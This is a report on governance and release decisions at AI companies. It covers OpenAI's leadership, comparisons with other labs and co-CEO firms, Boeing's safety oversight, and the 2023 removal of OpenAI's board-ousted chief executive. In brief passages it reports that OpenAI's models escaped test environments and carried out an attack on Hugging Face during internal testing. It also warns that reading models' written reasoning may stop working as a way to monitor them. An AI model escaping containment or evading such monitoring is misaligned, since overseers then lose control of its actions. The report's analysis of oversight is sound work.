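Most accounts of tension around Brockman come from anonymous sources and are mostly about business. In Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, one source described him as "a founder in founder mode" who was meeting more customers and teams than ever before. Another called the departures a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. Neither remark shows whether he would rush a model's release.

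*Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*, published by The Information on 17 November 2026, opens with Brockman calling Dresser in August to tell her that her time at the company was ending. If that is right, he can dismiss a senior executive himself, which is stronger evidence of his power than any title. The headline is the most direct suggestion in the press of a conflict over safety around him. On its own, it doesn't show who was on the other side or prove that he and Altman disagreed about a particular model.

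Altman and Brockman appeared together at The New York Times' DealBook Summit the next day. The interviewer asked whether the gap between their stakes in OpenAI could strain their relationship, and both played down the idea. Brockman recalled urging Altman to take shares when they set up the company, and called this one of their few disagreements, according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*.

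Altman and Brockman made compatible arguments about safety. Altman said the race between companies called for "more caution, not less caution", TheWrap reported. He also told the audience that he and Brockman strongly rejected a gradual handover of control to AI, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Brockman was more concerned with engineering, and warned that researchers may lose the ability to monitor models by reading their written reasoning, because advanced models do more of their computation without writing it out.

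Both also defended iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successive versions and learning from how people use them. Infobae quoted Altman as saying that some risks appear only once a product is in use in the outside world. Brockman thought it far more frightening to finish a system in isolation and then switch it on. Their shared belief that release is part of how a model becomes safe gives less reason to hope that one of them will restrain the other. That belief is reasonable for many product flaws, but it applies less to the Hugging Face attack, which came out of an internal test.

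On 30 November they signed an essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and said developers should show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each successive threshold. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor the models. Brockman had raised the same worry on stage.

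Joint statements during a lawsuit and before a share sale are weak evidence of what two executives say to each other in private. Political spending provides a little evidence beyond the company's own communications. CzechCrunch reported that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million to Leading the Future, a group that backs policies favourable to AI development, and that some employees criticised the donations. But a person can support light regulation and still insist on careful testing, so the donations do not show how he would vote on a release. On the public record, Altman and Brockman differ in emphasis and in what they manage, and a serious dispute between them over safety is possible but unproven.

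### The Amodeis at Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president, are brother and sister. Both came from OpenAI, where she was vice president for safety and policy. At Anthropic, he concentrates on research, strategy and public argument about AI, while she runs daily operations and much of the commercial side. This division resembles OpenAI's, but Anthropic has had it since its founding, whereas Brockman acquired most of his present duties at OpenAI in about five months.

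Anthropic and OpenAI differ more in who the second decision-maker is. Under the second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the second signature belonged to Jared Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Daniela Amodei, who ran the business, had no named part in the release decision. At OpenAI, the executive closest to Altman in power is also responsible for revenue.

Anthropic's arrangement relied on Kaplan's standing as a co-founder. A later officer who lacked that standing and reported to the chief executive would have more to lose by refusing to sign.

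Anthropic's prospectus has been available to investors since the company went public in November 2026. American securities rules require a prospectus to identify a company's executive officers and describe their business experience, but not to list every reporting line or identify who approves an AI model. To judge who controls releases, investors would need to ask Anthropic whom its Responsible Scaling Officer reports to and who could replace him. OpenAI filed its prospectus confidentially in June, so outsiders can't yet compare the two documents.

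### Google and Meta

Google has a simpler hierarchy. Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Google and its parent, Alphabet. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, reports to him. Hassabis co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. In 2023, Google merged it with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, to create Google DeepMind.

Hassabis oversees research, safety review and a major product, all under Pichai. In 2024 Google moved the Gemini app team into his unit, along with staff from its responsible AI teams, so that those staff would work closer to where the company builds its models. His unit also includes the AGI Safety Council, which Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, has led. Putting all of this under one executive makes it clear who is responsible when something goes wrong. But a safety reviewer who objects to a Gemini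 release is opposing something their own boss wants to ship, and Pichai, who could overrule Hassabis, has to answer to Alphabet's shareholders for the result.

At Meta the gap in authority between the top two executives is even wider. Mark Zuckerberg is chair, chief executive and controlling shareholder. Alexandr Wang joined as chief AI officer in June 2025, when Meta invested about $14 billion in Scale AI, the data-labelling company he had founded, and he took charge of a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Zuckerberg recruited him and can dismiss him. Zuckerberg could stop a model's release by refusing to approve it, but Meta's framework of February 2025 predates Wang's arrival, so it doesn't settle whether Wang could do the same. Wang has a large job but no authority independent of Zuckerberg, so calling them co-leaders would stretch the term.

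### Whether a second leader makes an unsafe release less likely

One argument for sharing power is that a co-founder can oppose a launch with much less fear of losing his job than an ordinary safety researcher, who has little protection. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" after they accused it of putting its corporate interests before safety, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). Other employees will have noticed the dismissals, whether or not they were justified.

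Brockman has that kind of standing, but there is no public record of him opposing a release that Altman wanted, or of Altman opposing one that he wanted. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because such objections would normally stay private. A bigger problem is that a second leader can object to caution as easily as to haste. Brockman was the public face of the GPT-6 Astra launch, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, and he is accountable for sales. If he and Altman disagreed about a delay, he might well be the one opposing it.

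Requiring two signatures deals with this problem, because either signatory can block a release but neither can approve one alone. Anthropic had this rule under the second version of its policy. OpenAI has two powerful founders but no such rule, so the benefit of having two depends on which of them is more cautious at the time and on whether Altman listens.

Sharing power can also keep the head of safety out of the product department. OpenAI has this separation for safety, since Glaese and Jain report to Chen, and Brockman can't remove them on his own authority. Security is less separate from product. Sottiaux is a product executive under Brockman, and Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați*, relaying a Reuters investigation, reported that Sottiaux coordinates the effort to strengthen the company's security infrastructure. Brockman has also been selling security. In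 September he was due to announce that operators of critical infrastructure would get wider access to OpenAI's tools, according to Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI is hosting 300 security leaders at its HQ on Thursday*. On 12 November he told a company conference that businesses would be only as well protected as the frontier model they use, as BuzzArena's *OpenAI développe des IA qui exploitent des failles* reported. The part of OpenAI that earns money from models able to break into computer systems is therefore also responsible for keeping the company's own models contained.

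The arrangement may still make it easier to move engineers to security work. Around August, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers from building products to security. Brockman runs the organisation those engineers belong to. An independent head of security would probably have had to persuade him or Altman to move them.

Critics of shared power worry most about problems that nobody is clearly responsible for, and the Hugging Face attack is a fair test of that concern. Keeping an AI agent inside a test environment takes both safety work, to predict what the model will try, and security work, to close the gaps it could use. Four months before the attack, OpenAI had put its safety and security teams in different parts of the company. The people who spoke to Reuters said researchers often changed internal testing tools without a rigorous security check of each change. One would expect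 this kind of failure where work is split between two departments.

The March split alone doesn't seem to explain the weaknesses, which already existed when Altman oversaw both teams directly. The Reuters sources described concerns that went back years, and one researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had warned internally in 2023 that the Chinese authorities might get hold of the company's technology. At most, the new structure failed to fix the weaknesses quickly, and constant change probably didn't help. Axios cited a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment were in the middle of a messy reorganisation just as OpenAI's models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI told Reuters that it protects its most sensitive projects with separate, restricted systems and regularly checks its internal tools.

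The same reporting complicates another objection, that warnings get lost between two reporting lines. Reuters' sources said their concerns had reached both the executives and the board. If so, the recipients did too little about them, and a simpler reporting structure would not have fixed that. The public facts don't show whether the three dismissed researchers' managers ignored the complaint, rejected it on the merits or never passed it up.

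Two founders may also protect each other. When OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, Brockman resigned in protest within hours, so the board lost the obvious successor. Pachocki quit too. Brockman now runs far more of the business than he did then, so a second joint departure would do more damage, which gives directors more reason to hesitate before removing Altman. The Amodeis are siblings as well as co-founders, and neither would probably be happy to take over if the other were dismissed. Google and Meta have less of this problem, because neither Hassabis nor Wang controls the rest of the company.

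### Should safety staff work inside research?

Chen's July reorganisation revived an old argument at OpenAI over whether safety staff should work inside research. Supporters say that most of what makes a model safe is settled before anyone reviews a finished product, as researchers choose the training data, decide which behaviour to reward and allocate computing power. In their view, a safety specialist who works with the researchers can change those choices while they are still easy to change, whereas one in a separate department sees the model late and can do little except delay it. Holmes's *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* made a case for combining the two groups in 2024, shortly after the resignation of the leaders of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Google gave a similar reason when it moved its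 responsible AI staff that year.

The counterargument is that safety specialists inside the research organisation may influence research but are not independent of it. They depend on its leaders for promotion, computing power and a place on the next project, and those leaders want to train stronger models. Jan Leike, one of the departing superalignment leaders, had run a group within research, yet he wrote in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, placed the July merger in a long line of disbanded teams and departures by safety staff. A company that reorganises its safety work this often also loses people who know why earlier safeguards exist.

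Events since July support both sides. In September Jain publicly explained why GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short, and OpenAI withheld it, so having a safety head inside research did not prevent the company from stopping a product. Nobody outside the company knows whether her team forced that decision or whether Chen and Altman had already made it. The same month Chen, who is in charge of building the models, defended OpenAI's safety record to the press after its agents' attacks. He may have been the best-informed person to do so, but he was also vouching for his own department.

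The two arguments are easier to reconcile than they seem because they concern different jobs. Specialists who design training and monitoring benefit from working beside researchers. The people who judge whether the resulting model is safe enough need someone other than the head of research to decide their careers. At OpenAI, the SAG makes that judgment, and its members serve one-year terms. Whether they can contradict Chen about a model his teams have spent months training therefore depends partly on who chooses the next year's members.

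## What shared leadership has done at other technology firms

Few large companies have had two chief executives. Between 1996 and 2020, fewer than 100 of 2,200 listed companies did, according to *Is It Time to Consider Co-CEOs?* (Feigen, Jenkins and Warendh, Harvard Business Review, 2022). Research on co-CEOs therefore relies on small samples, and most of it measures profits or share prices, so it is only indirect evidence of whether someone like Brockman could hold Altman back from an unsafe release. Boeing had a single chief executive, but its history is more useful here because approving an aircraft is a safety decision and a court has considered how Boeing's directors monitored safety.

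### What the co-CEO studies found

Feigen and two colleagues, all from consulting firms, examined 87 companies. While co-CEOs were in charge, shareholders earned an average of 9.5% a year, against 6.9% for each company's stock index, and nearly 60% of the companies beat their index. The researchers urged caution because the sample was small. Fortune (2020) found a similar advantage in 57 periods of co-leadership since 1997, with a median total return of 28% against 14% for the S&P 500. But the median partnership in Fortune's analysis lasted 2.1 years, while Feigen and colleagues found an average of about five.

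A stock index is a crude comparison, since companies with co-CEOs may differ from the rest in other ways. In *It Takes Two*, Arena, Ferris and Unlu (2011) tried to correct for this by using propensity scores to compare companies that seemed about equally likely to appoint co-CEOs. They identified 111 companies that had co-CEOs between 1998 and 2008, and found that the arrangement raised a company's market value. Ferris also looked at 30 companies that moved from one chief executive to two, and found that their shares rose 2.58% more than expected on the day of the announcement, according to Chief Executive's *Two for the Road*. There was little evidence that these companies ran any better, as Rim notes in *Co-CEOs are back in Corporate America*, so investors may have valued the idea of co-CEOs more than the results.

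Propensity scores can only correct for differences that someone has recorded. Two founders who have trusted each other for a decade are more likely to share the top job, and probably also more likely to run a company well, but no database records their trust. Timing also biases the results, because a company in trouble may go back to one chief executive, as SAP did after six months during the pandemic, and researchers then leave its later losses out of the pair's record.

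Arena and colleagues found that companies with co-CEOs tended to have less independent boards and fewer institutional shareholders. They suggested that two chief executives monitor each other, which makes up for weak outside supervision. Fischer (2011) reports in *Two CEOs Can Be Better Than One* that Ferris recommended the arrangement for companies whose chief executive has few natural checks. If mutual monitoring explains the pattern, that is encouraging for AI companies with powerful founders, but the same pattern would appear if dominant founders preferred compliant boards and partners they chose themselves.

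Krause, Priem and Love (2015), in *Who's in charge here?*, measured how evenly 71 pairs of executives at American companies shared power. As strategy+business explains in *Who's the Boss?*, they scored each executive on salary, time at the company, shareholding and whether he or she chaired the board. They then compared the gap between the two scores with the company's return on equity, which is its profit as a share of what shareholders have invested. Companies did better as one executive became more powerful than the other, but performance fell when the gap grew very large.

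This is probably because a senior partner can end an argument, which saves time and money. But if an AI model is unsafe, the company may need the argument to continue even when the senior partner wants to end it. In a study based on profit, any delay under Anthropic's old two-signature rule would count as a cost.

Some of the advice to co-CEOs has the same problem. Feigen and colleagues tell pairs to present a united front to employees and to take disagreements to the board only together. That makes sense for a disagreement over marketing, but if one co-CEO thinks a model is dangerous, the directors need to hear it even if the other doesn't want them to.

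### Why share prices are a poor measure of safety

Shareholder returns reflect harm to other people only once investors expect that harm to cost the company money. Boeing's shares closed at a record on 1 March 2019, four months after one of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 189 people, and nine days before a second crash killed 157. A study of Boeing's management using data from before the second crash would have found excellent returns.

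Researchers have come closest to measuring safety with ratings of corporate responsibility. *Two Heads May Be More Responsible Than One* (Hasija, Ellstrand and colleagues, 2017) compared 55 American companies that had co-CEOs with 55 similar companies that had one chief executive. It used ratings from the research firm KLD, which recorded strengths and concerns in seven areas, including products, employees and the environment. Companies with co-CEOs had more strengths and fewer concerns. The study left out 11 companies where the arrangement had lasted less than two years, on the grounds that this was too short to affect the ratings. That is reasonable, but it probably also removed some co-CEOs who fell out.

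In an Italian study, *The Ties That Bind Or Those That Tear Us Apart?*, Goergen, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) followed 76 listed companies from 2003 to 2020 and found more mixed results. Having co-CEOs was associated with better environmental, social and governance results at non-family companies and worse ones at family companies. They traced the worse results to leadership teams that mixed relatives with outsiders or included different generations, so the finding is little evidence about a brother and sister like the Amodeis. Results were better where one co-CEO also chaired the board, which fits Krause and colleagues' preference for a senior partner.

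Individual cases also show that having two chief executives does not guarantee good results. The restaurant chain Chipotle had two when an E. coli outbreak made its customers ill, and it went back to one in 2016 as the damage to its business mounted. Hasija and colleagues acknowledge that a close pair may also form an alliance more powerful than the board. They give the example of PetroTiger, an oil services company whose co-CEOs paid bribes to win a contract.

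### Who settled disputes at five technology firms

The five companies below split the work in broadly similar ways, usually with one person in charge of technology and another in charge of the business. They differed more in who could settle a dispute.

| Company and period | Division of work | Who could settle a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2001–2011 | Eric Schmidt: management and sales; Larry Page: engineering and products; Sergey Brin: engineering and deals | The three by discussion, with the founders' votes in the background |
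| Research In Motion, maker of the BlackBerry, until 2012 | Mike Lazaridis: engineering; Jim Balsillie: sales and finance | Nobody above the pair, who by the end also chaired the board together |
| Netflix, since 2023 | Ted Sarandos: content and marketing; Greg Peters: product and technology | The board, chaired at the start by co-founder Reed Hastings |
| Oracle, 2014–2019 and since 2025 | First Safra Catz (finance and operations) and Mark Hurd (sales); now Clay Magouyrk (AI infrastructure) and Mike Sicilia (industry applications) | Founder Larry Ellison, as chairman |
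| Spotify, since January 2026 | Gustav Söderström: product and technology; Alex Norström: the business side | Founder Daniel Ek, as executive chairman |

Schmidt was Google's chief executive, but Page and Brin told investors in 2004 that the three ran the company together, and that one of them often made a decision and briefed the others later. In January 2010, after hackers in China had attacked its systems, Google announced that it would stop censoring its search results there. Press reports said Brin had pushed for this while Schmidt wanted to stay in the market on the existing terms. Two months later Google sent its Chinese users to an uncensored site in Hong Kong. If the reports were right, Brin got the company to give up a product that Schmidt wanted to keep, despite having a lesser title. Brin also had formal power, because he and Page held shares with extra votes.

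Research In Motion had no such tie-breaker. Balsillie wanted to offer BlackBerry Messenger, its popular chat service, on other makers' phones. Lazaridis resisted because the service gave people a reason to buy a BlackBerry. They had not settled the matter when both stepped down as chief executives in January 2012. Their successor dropped the plan with Lazaridis's support, and Balsillie left the board. Feigen and colleagues likewise say that the company foundered when its leaders could not agree on a direction.

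Research In Motion's two chief executives could also agree on a bad release. In 2008 the company rushed out the Storm, a touchscreen phone meant to compete with Apple's iPhone. Both men were worried about competition, so sharing the job did little to slow the launch. Jacquie McNish and Sean Silcoff report in *Losing the Signal*, their history of the company, that the carrier Verizon later complained that nearly all of the first million phones needed replacing.

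Netflix has kept its two leaders' responsibilities distinct. In 2023 it appointed Peters, then its chief operating officer and head of product, to lead alongside Sarandos (SRI Executive, 2023). That spring it postponed a wider crackdown on password sharing by about a quarter because trials in other countries had suggested improvements. The work fell within Peters's half of the company, and no public dispute followed. Netflix expected the delay to increase its revenue eventually, so the episode shows that leaders with clearly divided work can postpone a project without a public dispute, but not whether they could do so if the delay only lost money.

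At Oracle, Larry Ellison was a strong chairman who could settle disagreements between the co-CEOs, but he could also have an interest in the outcome. In 2016 Oracle bought the software company NetSuite, of which Ellison owned about 40%, for $9.3 billion. A committee of independent directors negotiated the deal without him. Shareholders sued anyway, and the Delaware courts cleared him. An AI company that relies on a founder to settle a dispute over a release has a similar problem if the founder's fortune depends on the launch, and it may not have a committee ready to decide instead.

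Spotify's co-CEOs previously worked together as co-presidents. The company announced a higher-quality audio service in 2021 but did not launch it until September 2025. Asked about the delay in 2023, Söderström said the industry had changed. The feature needed his engineers as well as pricing and licensing terms that made sense for the business, so neither half of the company could deliver it alone. Ek has kept long-term strategy and the allocation of capital, according to SUCCESS's *Shared Leadership for Complex Times*. Spotify's co-CEOs, like Oracle's, therefore share the running of the company more than the final say over it.

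### Engineers and directors at Boeing

Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. In both accidents, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had told pilots little about the software. After the first crash, the company kept delivering the aircraft while it worked on a fix.

At the time, the senior engineers on each Boeing aircraft reported mainly to the executive who ran that aircraft as a business, and only secondarily to the company's chief engineer. The executive had a budget and a schedule to meet. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each MAX if its pilots needed simulator training. So an engineer who found a reason for more training was bringing an expensive problem to his own boss.

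Some Boeing employees also did certification work for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In a 2016 company survey that congressional investigators later made public, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. These employees had formal authority to withhold approval, but Boeing still paid them and controlled their careers.

Boeing's board had few formal ways to learn about safety problems. No board committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety, and safety was not a regular agenda item, according to *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, StudyBuddy Pro's case summary for law students. Dennis Muilenburg was both chief executive and chairman, so he led the board that supervised him.

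Boeing changed much of this after the second crash. In 2019 the board created a permanent safety committee and removed Muilenburg as chairman, then dismissed him in December. Engineers throughout the company began to report to the chief engineer, who reported to the chief executive. A new safety organisation took charge of investigating employees' concerns about undue pressure.

Boeing's changes had mixed results. In February 2024, an expert review ordered by Congress found that the company's reorganisation had made it harder to interfere with the employees who worked for the FAA, but that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and layoff rankings. A month earlier, a panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because the aircraft had left the factory without four bolts. The fault was in manufacturing rather than design, but it happened more than four years after the board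 set up its safety committee.

### The directors' duty to monitor safety

Boeing's shareholders sued its directors in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. They relied on the *Caremark* doctrine, named after a 1996 case, which requires directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company's main risks. Directors can breach this duty by failing to set up any system for reporting those risks to the board, or by knowingly ignoring warnings. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court applied the doctrine to food safety at an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak.

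Shareholder suits that accuse directors of failing to oversee their company rarely succeed. The judge in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law" (quoted in Mondaq, 2021), but she allowed most of the case against the directors to go ahead (Zurn, 2021). According to The D&O Diary (2021), the shareholders had alleged enough to support both their claims that the board had no system for overseeing safety before the first crash and that it ignored warning signs between the first and the second.

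That ruling came before any trial, when a court has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true. The parties then settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, so no court decided whether the directors had broken their duty. The judge dismissed the claims against Boeing's executives (Potter Anderson, *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*). In 2023 another Delaware judge held, in a case about McDonald's, that executives have a duty of oversight too. *Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) places the Boeing ruling in a series of cases in which directors faced possible personal liability after product safety failures.

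### Applying Boeing's experience to AI models

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so their directors have the same duty. Safety is at least as central to a company whose models can break into computer systems as it is to an aircraft maker. A board committee that regularly receives safety reports would largely meet the first part of the duty. The second part may be harder to meet. No director can claim to be unaware of the Hugging Face attack, which is itself a warning. If security concerns at OpenAI also reached the board before the attack, as Reuters' sources said, a court could ask what the directors did about them.

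The duty is to monitor, and directors can meet it and still make bad decisions. Directors who read a worrying report, questioned management and then allowed a release would probably not be liable, even if the model did serious harm. The claim belongs to the company, and shareholders bring it to recover the company's losses, so a member of the public harmed by a model would need some other basis for suing. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 greatly increased the number of people who could bring such a claim as shareholders.

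Of OpenAI's employees, the security staff on Brockman's side of the company are in the position most like that of Boeing's engineers before 2019. The safety staff, who work under research, are in a better position. Boeing's managers kept their influence over pay after the reporting lines changed, so an assessor should also ask who sets a safety reviewer's salary and who could lay the reviewer off.

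Aviation has a much stronger outside check than AI does. Boeing needed the FAA's certificate before it could sell the 737 MAX, and after the second crash the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months. AI companies don't need a regulator's certificate to release a model in the United States. Investigators could also use the wreckage and flight recorders from the two 737 MAX crashes to work out what had gone wrong, and engineers could test a repair against a known fault. AI developers are often less able to explain why a model misbehaved, which makes it harder for a board to tell whether a fix has worked.

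## How OpenAI's board removed its chief executive in 2023 and why he returned

OpenAI's directors were freer than Boeing's to put safety ahead of profit. On Friday 17 November 2023 they used the strongest power a board has and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but they agreed to take him back the following Tuesday night.

### A board with no duty to investors

OpenAI was still under its original nonprofit board, whose directors owed their duty to the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, not to investors' profits. Investors could not vote the directors out, and Microsoft had no board seat despite having invested billions of dollars. OpenAI had advised investors in writing to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

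Three of the six directors were executives: Altman, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A majority needed four votes, so the outsiders could not remove Altman unless one of the executives joined them, and Sutskever did. He later testified that he had been thinking about his concerns over Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

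The outsiders also had a reason to hurry. In October 2023 Toner and colleagues had published a paper that compared OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot. Altman objected, and Toner says he then lied to other directors to get her off the board. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* notes that her account matches earlier newspaper reports. The essayist Gwern, quoted by Willison (2023), reasoned that if she were removed, the three executives would outnumber the two remaining outsiders and could appoint new directors who agreed with Altman. That assumes Sutskever would have voted with Altman, which by then was doubtful.

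### What the directors say they had not heard about releases

Toner first said publicly in May 2024 that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). In testimony two years later, she said she had seen screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026).

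Altman disputed her recollection in 2024. He said OpenAI had regarded ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, built on a model that had been available for months, and that he had discussed release plans with the board. Both accounts could be true if he described a general plan but did not tell the board about this launch beforehand. The blog post *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* similarly distinguishes withholding the news from lying about it.

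The test in India is a clearer breach. In late 2022 Microsoft tried an early version of the unreleased GPT-4 on Bing users there. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board to approve such uses beforehand, and it had not approved this one. Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Altman, that an outside director learned of the test from an employee in a hallway, after a six-hour board meeting at which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it. Microsoft at first told The New York Times that the test had not used OpenAI's models, but later confirmed that it had and said the joint board approved the test only afterwards. It is less clear when Altman learned that Microsoft had skipped the review.

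Two other complaints concern what Altman said about these reviews. According to Hagey, he claimed in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three disputed additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one of them.

The second complaint comes from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. She testified that Altman wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. Hagey identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo and writes that the company's top lawyer denied having given that advice. Altman said this to Murati rather than to the board, so it is only indirect evidence that he misled directors. His general answer in court was that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was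 not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026).

The directors could have done more to inform themselves. Nathan Labenz, an outside tester of GPT-4, wrote in 2023 that before its release he had taken his worries about its safeguards to a director, who had not yet tried the model. OpenAI also had no published safety framework until December 2023, a month after the crisis, when it issued the first version of its Preparedness Framework. Until then the outside directors depended largely on Altman, or on chance, to learn what the company was about to release.

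### From Friday's call to Tuesday's agreement

Altman joined a video call at noon on Friday from a Las Vegas hotel, where he was preparing to watch a Formula One race. Sutskever told him that he was fired and that an announcement was coming. Altman asked how he could help, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因"缺乏信任"被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), which retells the episode from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*.

The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this hindered its work. OpenAI declined to say what he had not been candid about. O'Brien (2023) reported in *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* that the board made Murati interim chief executive and that Microsoft, which had learned of the decision only minutes before the public did, said it remained committed to her and her team.

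The directors had also removed Brockman from the board, but expected him to stay on as president. He resigned instead. The Information reported that three senior researchers, Pachocki, Szymon Sidor and Aleksander Madry, also resigned that night. Madry led a team that evaluated potential risks from AI, so the board could not count on support even from people who worked on safety.

Over the weekend investors pressed for Altman's return. Murati was also working to bring him back, and on Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. The directors also approached Anthropic about a merger, but Dario Amodei declined. Within hours of Shear's appointment, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there.

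On Monday employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever, who had told Altman of his dismissal three days earlier, also signed.

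Many of the signatories also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion. Altman's removal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned.

Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive. Brockman came back too. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. As concessions to the old directors, Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and Altman accepted an independent investigation. Microsoft soon gained a non-voting observer on the board.

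### Why the legal power was not enough

The board kept all its legal powers despite these pressures. Employees could resign, but they had no vote on who ran the company. Microsoft could hire Altman but could not appoint a director. A failed share sale would have cost the staff money but left the nonprofit in control. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors could have outvoted him, so the board could lawfully have refused to reinstate Altman.

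The directors could no longer achieve anything by refusing to reinstate Altman. If most of the staff had gone to Microsoft, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with hardly anyone to run it. The same researchers would have gone on building similar models for a company that answered to ordinary shareholders. This would have left the board with less influence over AI development, which it wanted to make safer.

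Microsoft's offer probably mattered most because it made the employees' threat to leave credible. Instead of having to find new jobs and a new source of computing power, hundreds of people could have moved together to a company that already supplied OpenAI's computers and had rights to much of its technology. The share sale gave them another reason to want Altman back, but nobody can separate its effect from that of loyalty or anger at the lack of an explanation. Altman has credited the staff's support to a shared mission, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026).

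The directors also came under legal pressure. Toner said that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her, according to *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023). The lawyer had argued that the directors would breach their duties if the company fell apart. Toner replied that its collapse could be "consistent with the mission", as The Decoder reported in *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*. Her view of the law was defensible because the directors' duty was to a mission, but it was likely to alarm employees who had spent years building the company.

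### The law firm's review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust had led to Altman's dismissal. It did not find that the previous board had acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. It concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. Altman rejoined the board when the review ended.

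The firm also criticised the directors for moving quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning important partners and without letting Altman respond. They had not expected to destabilise the company.

The board that commissioned the review was formed as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and outsiders have seen only OpenAI's summary of the review. But Toner, who had good reason to dispute that summary, had already said in December 2023 that the decision to remove Altman was about trust, not AI safety.

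The finding rules out a popular account that the board dismissed Altman to stop a dangerous model. But the complaints about releases remain, and several concern whether he told the truth about safety reviews. Directors can't supervise safety if they can't rely on such statements, even if no particular model worries them.

### Toner's account and the Musk trial

Toner added to her allegations in her 2024 interview on The TED AI Show, *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*. She said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors could not tell how well those processes worked. She also said he had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. OpenAI said he held the fund temporarily and had no financial interest in it.

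In November 2026 Toner told The Verge's podcast *Decoder* that she would "of course" vote the same way again and that the directors had known it would be painful. She also said the world is in a bad position if its hopes depend on one person being trustworthy, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She argued for structures that involve more people.

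By then several of those involved had testified under oath in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started the rival company xAI. He accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of abandoning the nonprofit mission. He wanted tens of billions of dollars, the reversal of the company's restructuring, and the removal of Altman and Brockman. The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026.

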